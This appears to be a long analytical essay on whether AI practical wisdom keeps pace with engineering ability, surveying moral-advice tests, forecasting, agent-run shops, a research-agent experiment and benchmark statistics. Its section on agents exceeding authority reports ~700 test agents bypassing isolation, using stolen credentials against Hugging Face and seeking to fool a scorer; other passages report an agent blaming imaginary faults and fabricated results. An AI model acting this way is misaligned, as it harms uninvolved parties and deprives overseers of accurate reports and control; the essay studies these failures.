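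Zhu and Lazar distinguish four tasks: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits. Their rubric-writing test mostly covers identifying facts and considerations. Weighing them is closer to practical wisdom, and the evidence there is less favourable to AI. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Nunes and colleagues (2024), who found "moral hypocrisy" in models, meaning gaps between the abstract principles a model endorses and its judgements of particular cases. People are inconsistent in both ways too, so a fair comparison would test them on the same variations.

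### Scales of wise reasoning

Psychologists who study wisdom have tried to score how people reason instead of the conclusions they reach. The Berlin Wisdom Model, the basis of the first comprehensive research programme on the subject, defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the important and difficult issues of human life. Its criteria include recognising that people's values and circumstances differ and that life is uncertain. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, emphasise metacognition, by which they mean managing one's own problem-solving strategies. Their examples are intellectual humility, perspective-taking, and adapting to the context.

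Suppose two sisters disagree about whether to sell their late mother's house, and one of them asks for advice. A rater would score each answer on whether the adviser admits gaps in their knowledge, describes the absent sister's position fairly, and looks for a compromise both sisters could accept. The rater can then compare an AI's total score with people's without knowing whether the sisters should sell.

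A language model can learn to express doubt and recommend compromise on every question. An answer that always includes "I may be wrong" gets full marks for humility but doesn't help the reader decide when to trust it. Expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear mostly where the adviser is mistaken, and checking that requires some kind of answer key. Compromise can also be bad advice, as when two sisters are disputing a will that one of them forged and a compromise would reward her for the forgery.

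*Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) argues that current measures of wisdom are also flawed even for people, because they rely on self-reports and seldom reflect the humility and uncertainty of wise reasoning. It instead showed 100 people pictures of moral dilemmas, had them think aloud, and converted what they said into scores for five components of wisdom and a separate score for confidence.

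Self-report is worse still as evidence about an AI. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models questionnaires designed for people on subjects such as self-reflection, control of emotions and open-mindedness. A model that agrees with a statement about examining its own thoughts has produced the text a thoughtful person would produce, whether or not it examines anything. Other parts of the benchmark are more informative because they have right answers. They test, for instance, whether a model ignores how common something is when estimating a probability, or continues with a failing plan because of the money already spent. Zhou and colleagues found that models were highly rational overall, that larger ones did better, and that models did better on concrete scenarios than on abstract ones. Their models included GPT-4o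 and Llama 2, so these results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

The benchmark also shows how far rationality can differ from wisdom. It includes the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game is played once, Zhou and colleagues count betrayal as the rational choice because it is the game's equilibrium. They separately reward cooperation in indefinitely repeated games. Few people would seek advice from someone who betrays colleagues they will never meet again, yet that person would do well on both measures.

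In an opinion article that discusses how developers might build and benchmark wise AI, Johnson and colleagues argue that AI particularly struggles with wise metacognition. If they are right, the weakness should be more apparent in how a model manages a long project of its own than in what it writes about someone else's dilemma.

### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament asks for the probabilities of events that will or won't happen by a stated date. Nobody has to be wise enough to judge the answers because time supplies them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average over all questions of

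(p − o)²

where p is the probability the entrant gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and an entrant who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. If an entrant thinks the chance of an event is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

It takes many questions to show convincingly that an AI forecasts better than people. Suppose an AI's Brier score is better than a human team's by 0.01 on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions (both numbers are invented). The standard error of the average difference is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of questions, so the lead reaches twice its standard error only after 1,600 questions. More are needed if the questions aren't independent, such as when fifty of them are about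 the same election. The organisers also have to make sure that the AI's training data doesn't contain the answers and that the AI isn't copying the forecasts of the people it is competing against.

Forecasting tournaments test part of practical wisdom, because anyone deciding what to do needs some idea of what will follow. But decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how many people would use a footbridge if the town built it, and nobody can check that forecast if the town doesn't build it. Organisers also choose questions that will have a clear answer within months, which excludes most of what matters in a career or a marriage. And even a perfect forecast of the number of users doesn't determine whether the bridge is worth more than a new roof for the school, so an AI could win every tournament and still give poor advice about what to aim for.

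An agent also has to predict whether its own work will succeed so that it knows when to stop or ask for help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that in their tests on standard benchmarks, frontier models remained poor at telling their successes from their failures even as their success rates rose.

### Running a shop

Another kind of test puts an AI in charge of something and lets it decide what to do. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* describes a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, to test whether an AI can turn $100,000 of seed capital into $1 million of profit. The AI would have to choose a good idea, set priorities, hire people, avoid being cheated, and decide when to stick to its plan and when to change it. The essay argues that benchmarks leave out this kind of judgement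 because they measure what is easy to measure.

Anthropic tried something smaller in Project Vend, in which its model Claude ran a shop that was a fridge with a payment system. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to the customers, who were Anthropic employees. Toner found it very impressive that the shop worked, but she also describes some odd decisions. When Claude was offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said it would consider the offer but wasn't very interested. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It sometimes gave customers made-up account details for payment. It once told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

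In AI Village, a public website where several companies' models pursue shared or competing goals, one goal was to sell merchandise. Google's Gemini sold some and then wrote a blog post about the technical faults that had held it back, such as a button that didn't respond. All but one of the faults were imaginary. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place and attributed its own errors to technical faults.

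These failures are of different kinds. Refusing $100 for an item that costs $15 is poor judgement by any standard. Clicking in the wrong place is a problem with using a computer, and becomes a failure of judgement only when the agent blames the website and carries on. Inventing payment details is a factual error. Any of these can make a shop lose money, so profit alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. The models were also from 2025, so their mistakes are more useful as examples of what such a test can reveal than as evidence about current systems.

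Simulated businesses are cheaper than real ones, and an assessor can run the same one hundreds of times with different managers, human and AI, which would help separate skill from luck. But the designers have to decide beforehand how customers and suppliers will react, so a manager can do well by learning the designers' assumptions. A more serious limitation for judging practical wisdom is that both real and simulated businesses fix the aim, which is to make money. They therefore measure what an earlier section called strategy, and a manager who made a profit by cheating customers would pass.

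### The experiment with unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on whether an AI's engineering ability and judgement can reach different levels, because it tested both in the same agents on the same job. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. Researchers who wrote that paper, and had spent months on the question, then reviewed what the agent produced.

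They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, separate computing credits, and internet access.

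The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. The only technical help people gave was to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The logs show where the projects went wrong. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration, but after five hours it got some encouraging results from the first of three methods and dropped the other two. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on small tests, and never looked for a seventh, although it had about 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more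 than half of their budget for the model unspent.

Copies of the model reviewed the agents' drafts throughout. They never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they did not decide to start again. This was partly because the reviews listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Deciding to start again would have required something close to knowing when to stop, which is part of the definition of practical wisdom used here.

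Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result with a different model and different software. When they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the agent found better data but again made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample, and there are other reasons for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will come soon. The co-authors also disagree about whether the agents fell short because of a lack of creativity, poor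 judgement or a tendency to get locked into early beliefs. The standard was very high too. Most people, including most engineers, could not write a paper for NeurIPS, so the experiment compares AI with accomplished researchers, not with the median adult. Newer models have since appeared.

Even so, the contrast within each project is hard to dismiss, because the agents had the same time, tools and reviewers for the engineering as for the research. It also surprised informed people. Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would be at least a weak accept, which was reasonable (its Brier score was 0.09). But nine of the eleven who described likely failures were too pessimistic about the engineering, expecting the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve.

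### When agents exceed their authority

A person who runs a shop badly loses money. An agent can also do things that nobody authorised, as several did in 2026. An agent that does this may not know better, may know better but fail to act on that knowledge, or may have aims that its developers didn't intend. Only the first is plainly a lack of practical wisdom as an ability.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise authorised the agent to break into one program through one specific weakness. By mistake, some exercises were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate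 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, where they used other people's credentials and accessed private data. Hugging Face was not part of any exercise and had not agreed to be attacked.

The agents were mostly trying to find out how the exercises were scored. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking, but they believed a scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They hoped something at Hugging Face would help them fool the program.

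#### Did the agents know better?

Many agents recognized that they were exceeding their authority. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that they or others were doing something unintended, and found none that concluded the attack was part of the exercise. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Agents could also apply ordinary norms to new cases. When one considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, it asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating someone outside the test, and they dropped it.

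The agents were much worse at judging whether the attack was worth the trouble. The check they feared did not exist, and according to METR, they could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Some thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scoring system. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help and only hoped to find something interesting. Agents also tried to predict when their computers would next reset, but they based their patterns on very little data and were wrong. So the agents lacked wisdom in how they pursued their goal, but they did recognize that they had gone outside their instructions.

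#### Did they fail to act on what they knew?

The agents' knowledge of their authority had little effect on what they did. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but concluded that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

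This looks like the familiar human failing of going along with a group despite seeing that what it is doing is wrong. Tests of advice can miss this failing because they put a dilemma to one model at a time. If an assessor had asked any of these agents whether it was acceptable to attack an uninvolved company, the agent would probably have given a satisfactory answer.

#### Did they have other aims?

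The behaviour also makes sense if the agents wanted a passing score and cared little about how they got it. METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. On this account, the agents had one or more aims that conflicted with OpenAI's, and they treated their sense of what was authorised as just another fact to take into account.

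Weakness and other aims both fit the evidence better than ignorance about authority does, but the evidence doesn't show which of the two is right. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR could not run the main model involved, and it relied on AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its choice.

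A better test might be an experiment in which an assessor restates the limits just before an agent acts, without changing the score the agent can earn. An agent that had ignored the limits only because its peers did should then usually stop, while one that pursues the score regardless of the limits should continue whenever it expects nobody to notice.

#### Other cases

Agents also exceeded their authority in an incident involving a Medicare portal, and OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed to stay within scope. All three explanations predict that agents will go outside their scope, so neither case by itself favours one of them. To count either as a lack of judgement, an assessor would need to find that the agents had misunderstood what they were allowed to do, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the agents had lost track of the limits during a long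 task. Kirgis and colleagues saw a harmless form of this forgetting, in which agents acknowledged rules about exploration and length early on and later ignored them. If reminders had been enough to keep GPT-6.1 Astra within its limits, forgetting would be the more likely cause there too.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped the environments meant to contain them, or made up results. This count measures how often agents act badly, but forecasters would learn more about practical wisdom if investigators also recorded whether the agent in each incident had recognised the limit it crossed.

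### What would count as crossing the threshold

If practical wisdom means only the ability to judge well, an assessor can leave out cases in which an agent judged well but acted badly. If it also includes acting on good judgement, as it did for Aristotle, all three kinds of failure count against the AI. Forecasters should say which sense they mean. The second sense is more useful to anyone deciding whether to give an AI responsibility, and it is harder to satisfy.

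A reasonable test of the fuller sense would compare an AI with people who have several years' experience of a job that depends on judgement, such as running a small charity. Each manager, human or AI, would run a similar charity for a year, with the same budget and the same written limits on authority. The assessors would create some situations in which the right course is to abandon a project, question an instruction or ask for permission. They would record each manager's recommendations and actions separately. Experienced trustees who did not know which managers were AI would rank the results at the end of the year and again several years later.

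The delay would help when the judges are less wise than the AI. Suppose the trustees disagreed with the AI about a number of decisions and marked it down at first. If they later came to agree with it more often than they turned out to be right, this would be evidence that the AI had judged better. The AI should have no chance to argue with them in the meantime, or the test would measure how persuasive it is.

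The AI would cross the threshold if the trustees ranked its work above the median manager's and it exceeded its authority no more often than the managers did. The second condition needs a lot of evidence because serious breaches are rare. If an agent commits no breach in n independent trials, the highest breach rate r consistent with that record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r is roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, an assessor needs about 3,000 trials without a breach. Trials of agents that can influence one another are not independent, so the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to one failure than to 700.

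AI has already crossed some easier thresholds. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote moral advice that people rated above the advice of a representative sample of adults. The best models of early 2026 roughly matched professional philosophers at listing the considerations that bear on a moral problem, and some very small models were not far behind. Neither task requires an AI to make a decision and live with the result. On open-ended research, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not reach the level of accomplished researchers. As for conduct, the great majority of experienced professionals would not break into another company, even if their assigned task were impossible and their colleagues were doing it.

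Whether AI surpasses people first in engineering or in practical wisdom therefore depends on how strict the thresholds are. GPT-4o crossed the easiest threshold for advice more than a year before any model had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a contractor four hours, so a forecaster who uses those two standards should conclude that practical wisdom came first. A forecaster who requires responsible conduct over months should compare it with an equally strict standard for engineering, such as delivering whole projects. AI hasn't met either of these stricter standards yet.

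## How to test whether the two abilities rise together

Engineering ability is much easier to measure than practical wisdom. A forecaster can use the trend in engineering to estimate the trend in practical wisdom, but only if the two rise together.

Researchers can look for a link by tracking how uneven a model's abilities are from one version to the next. They can also check whether the models that do best on one test do best on others, or compare how fast AI improves at different kinds of work.

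### Measuring how uneven a model is

Morris and colleagues, who count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people, also propose a number for how far it departs from smoothness. They first express each score relative to human scores on the same task:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. A z of 2 means the model scored two standard deviations above the human average, which is better than about 98% of people if their scores follow a normal distribution.

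They then clip the extremes. With a limit C of, say, 3, any z above 3 counts as 3 and any z below −3 counts as −3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

Without a limit, one task at which the model is vastly superhuman could swamp all the others, and a task that no person can do could give an infinite score. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (z′ − z̄′)² )

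where z̄′ is their average. J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. The change from one model to the next is the new J minus the old one, so a negative change means that the model has become smoother.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two versions of Google's Gemini and two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

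| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z-scores. It is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). J fell by about 0.6 because Gemini improved more at the puzzles, where it had been weak, than at mathematics.

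Part of this fall may come from the tests themselves. The mathematics contest has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z of 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. Any model with full marks on both has a J of 0.47, whatever the gap between its abilities, because the tests can't measure ability above a perfect score. The baselines also differ, because Morris and colleagues compare the model with experts on mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles. Comparing its mathematics with that of typical adults would have raised both the z for mathematics and the index.

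Clipping can make the index move in the wrong direction. Suppose a model's z-score rises from 5 to 8 in engineering and from 0 to 1 in practical wisdom.

| | Engineering | Practical wisdom | J without clipping | J with clipping at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Newer model | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The two abilities have moved further apart, but the clipped index makes them appear to converge. Morris and colleagues call the ceiling "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance (z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1). Either cutoff would give the ceiling a meaning, but both engineering scores in the example would still be above it.

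For forecasting which ability crosses its threshold first, clipping matters less than the fact that the index doesn't show which ability is ahead. Once AI has passed the engineering threshold, further gains in engineering don't change the date on which it did so. But a J of 1.5 could describe either a brilliant engineer with average judgement or a wise adviser with average engineering skill. The index also depends on how many tasks of each kind the assessor includes. If a model has a z of 2 on one engineering task and −1 on one wisdom task, J is 1.5. If the assessor adds 18 more engineering tasks on which the model also has a z of 2, J falls to about 0.65, although neither ability has changed.

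A forecaster should therefore keep the separate z-scores, which Morris and colleagues call a jaggedness profile, and track the ones for engineering and practical wisdom. This requires a human average and standard deviation for practical wisdom. Assessors could get both from a trial like the one proposed earlier, in which trustees rank the managers of similar charities, if the trustees also scored each manager.

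### Looking for a general factor

The second method treats each AI model like a person taking a set of tests. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have found that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. They summarise this tendency as a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

Principal component analysis is a common way to test whether abilities rise together. Each model can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its coding score on the horizontal axis and its science score on the vertical axis. If models that score well on coding also score well on science, the points lie close to an upward-sloping line. The first principal component is the direction of that line, and the share of variance it explains is the share of the points' total spread along it. The second component is at right angles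 to the first and captures the remaining spread. With more tests, the chart has more dimensions, but the idea is the same.

If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in scores. If the four tests are uncorrelated, it still explains 25%, which is the lowest share possible with four tests.

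The first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in tests of people, and more in tests of AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found about 66% across 591 models. Krakauer's own data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90%. The five benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM-8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond).

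#### Later models are better at everything

Much of this agreement could arise because models improve with time. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words, but a tall eight-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. Similarly, any two abilities that developers have improved will correlate strongly across models released over several years, even if the abilities are unrelated.

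Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71. So models that are unusually good at one of these tests for their release date tend to be unusually good at the others.

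This still doesn't mean one ability produces the other. Developers release small and large models in the same month, and the large ones are usually better at everything. A common factor can also come from training on much the same text. If the link between engineering and judgement depends on developers spending money on both, it could weaken when they spend mainly on one.

#### Has the general factor weakened?

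Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

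The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models have begun to specialise. If that is right, the tendency of every ability to rise together may have been temporary.

The fall is weak evidence, mainly because the last figure comes from four models. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.43 between two tests taken by four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98, which is almost the full possible range. Scores from four models can also yield at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that the data are too few to confirm a second factor.

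Besides specialisation, near-perfect scores could explain the lower correlations. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks. When every model scores between 90% and 95%, much of the difference between them comes from chance and errors in the questions, so the correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release and kept all the earlier ones, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. However, the large differences between old and new models dominate the growing pool, so this method would probably miss a recent change. Models may have specialised after September 2024, but neither analysis can establish that.

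#### What is left after removing the general factor

Krakauer next removed the first component and checked which benchmarks were still correlated. Competition mathematics correlated positively with advanced science (0.59), as did school mathematics with programming (0.53). School mathematics and advanced science were negatively correlated (−0.80). Krakauer concludes that models have two groups of abilities beneath the general factor, one for difficult reasoning and one for carrying out procedures.

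The negative correlations largely result from the arithmetic rather than from real trade-offs. Because all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, removing it leaves each model with five scores that must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above average on one benchmark therefore has to be below average on others. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts, this alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are more informative because the arithmetic pushes correlations down.

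One of the weakest of Krakauer's original correlations, at 0.04, was between programming and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge. This correlation may also be distorted by a small sample and near-perfect programming scores. But it shows that a strong general factor across a set of tests doesn't guarantee that every pair of them is strongly correlated.

### One number for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a related method that assumes a general factor instead of looking for one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it. They wanted to compare AI systems that had taken different tests, because developers stop using a benchmark once it becomes too easy. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

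score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 3 (both invented), GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

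Ho and colleagues estimated every C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They chose this statistical model for its simplicity, and acknowledge that no single number can really capture what an AI model can do. It works fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. It also predicts METR's time horizons, which measure software ability, better than most individual benchmarks. A general index alone is therefore already a good guide to software engineering.

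A good fit on existing benchmarks can't show whether the index also predicts practical wisdom. Benchmarks whose scores the formula predicts badly are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. If companies can improve some abilities more than others in this way, the order in which AI surpasses people in engineering and in judgement may depend partly on which company builds AGI first.

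The same approach could test the link between engineering and wisdom. An analyst would add several tests of judgement to the 38 benchmarks and check whether newer models fall further and further below the scores the formula predicts on those tests. If they did, judgement would be rising more slowly than general capability.

Even with a perfect fit, where a single number explains every score, AI could pass the two thresholds at different times, because the formula gives each benchmark its own difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a test of judgement is 1.1 units more difficult than a test of engineering. At that rate, the best models would reach 50% on the judgement test two years after they reached 50% on the engineering test.

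### Comparing growth in different domains

The third method compares trends directly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the time-horizon measure beyond METR's own software tasks to existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. Most published results give one overall percentage per model, not a pass or fail for each task. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, then calculated the time horizon that would produce the published score.

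| Domain | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

Computer use and software show that two abilities can rise together and still be far apart. The time horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter, which puts it about 5.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, computer use will reach any given level about 23 months after software does, even as the gap in minutes grows. This agrees with METR's own estimate of about two years.

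With self-driving, the delay grows. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, whereas Tesla's doubled about 0.6 times a year. The ratio between two such horizons would grow more than fivefold every year. A forecaster can apply the delay measured today to later thresholds if practical wisdom resembles computer use. If it resembles self-driving, that forecast will be too early, and the error will grow with each higher threshold.

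These comparisons are rough. METR describes any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy, and for many benchmarks it had to estimate how long people take. A gap can also have a mundane cause. On OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Better software for clicking could quickly close part of such a gap without any change in the model's reasoning.

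The choice of domains may also make progress look more uniform than it is. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR notes that the key skills of managers and nurses are mostly missing from its data. Those jobs depend heavily on judgement, so METR has no trend for the domains most relevant to practical wisdom.

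It is also unclear whether practical wisdom has a time horizon. The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR found that this was barely true for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81.7% right on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes, which implies a 50% horizon of over 1,000 minutes of video, too long to be useful. Decisions may have the same problem. A director may need ten minutes to decide to close a failing department and a week to prepare its budget, but the decision can easily be harder. For such domains, METR suggests reporting a plain percentage, which is also easier to compare with a human baseline.

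Later measurements have mostly extended the software trend, so they add evidence only about engineering. OpenAI's figures for October 2026, described earlier, cover several kinds of work inside one company, but they compare success rates rather than how fast each ability improves. MIT's study of labour-market tasks covers a wider range of jobs, and a later section discusses it in connection with sudden jumps.

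### Tests that come closer to judgement

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) measures some components of practical wisdom. The researchers collected about 19,500 items from existing benchmarks, and two language models rated how much each item demands of various mental capabilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5. A statistical model then estimated each AI's level on eight dimensions, based on which items it passed or failed. The study covered six systems from Google and OpenAI, none of which is among the strongest available now.

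On average, the systems scored 4.08 for social cognition, which involves inferring what other people think and feel, and 1.99 for planning and simulating actions. This is the opposite of the popular view that AI is good at technical work and bad with people. But the same level on two dimensions doesn't mean equal ability, so the averages don't show that AI is closer to surpassing people socially than in planning. The raw pass rates were also much closer, at 65% for items that required social cognition and 57% for those that required planning.

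The systems also differed widely in planning, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25, the next best system 2.37, and the other four about 1.3 on average. The differences in knowledge and language were much smaller. So an ability that is weak in most models can rise quickly in a newer one, and a forecaster shouldn't treat today's profile as permanent. The 4.25 is doubtful, though, because almost no items had a planning demand as high as 4. The tests were also mostly text-based and included little long-term planning.

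Engineering and judgement both require planning, so better planning should help with both, which is a reason to expect them to rise together. When Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which capabilities their most important activities require, planning was among the highest-rated for nearly every activity. The employees also ranked problem solving and decision making at or near the top in every type of job. However, they were describing what people need. Prunty and colleagues point out that human programmers rely heavily on planning, whereas AI often succeeds at coding by matching statistical patterns. If so, AI could improve at coding without getting better at planning, and its judgement would not improve.

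#### Reasoning and resistance to bias

Zhou and colleagues, whose rationality benchmark appeared in the previous section, looked for correlations between theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs and reasoning, and practical rationality, which concerns decisions. The two were strongly correlated across about twenty models from 2022 to 2024, and most correlations between subjects such as economics and cognitive science were positive. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with high theoretical and low practical rationality. Correlations were weakest for the practical part of psychology, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its questions about controlling emotions.

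This correlation may reflect model size, much as Krakauer's partly reflects time. The models ranged from about 6 billion parameters to a size that Zhou and colleagues estimate at 1.8 trillion, and larger models did better overall. The benchmark's measures of practical rationality also don't closely match practical wisdom, as the previous section explained.

A stricter test is to see how both abilities change when a developer improves one of them. Zhou and colleagues report scores on their cognitive science tests for three reasoning models and for comparable models without reasoning training. The table shows simple averages of the models' scores on seven reasoning tests and five tests of resistance to bias, on a scale from 0 to 1.

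| Comparison | Reasoning | Resistance to bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek R1 | 0.89 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.61 |
| Qwen 32B to a version trained on R1's outputs | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.62 |

In the two cases where reasoning improved a lot, resistance to bias barely changed. The Qwen comparison is the cleanest because both models started from the same network. These results suggest that an ability with clear right answers can improve without much effect on one closer to everyday judgement, even though the two are strongly correlated across models.

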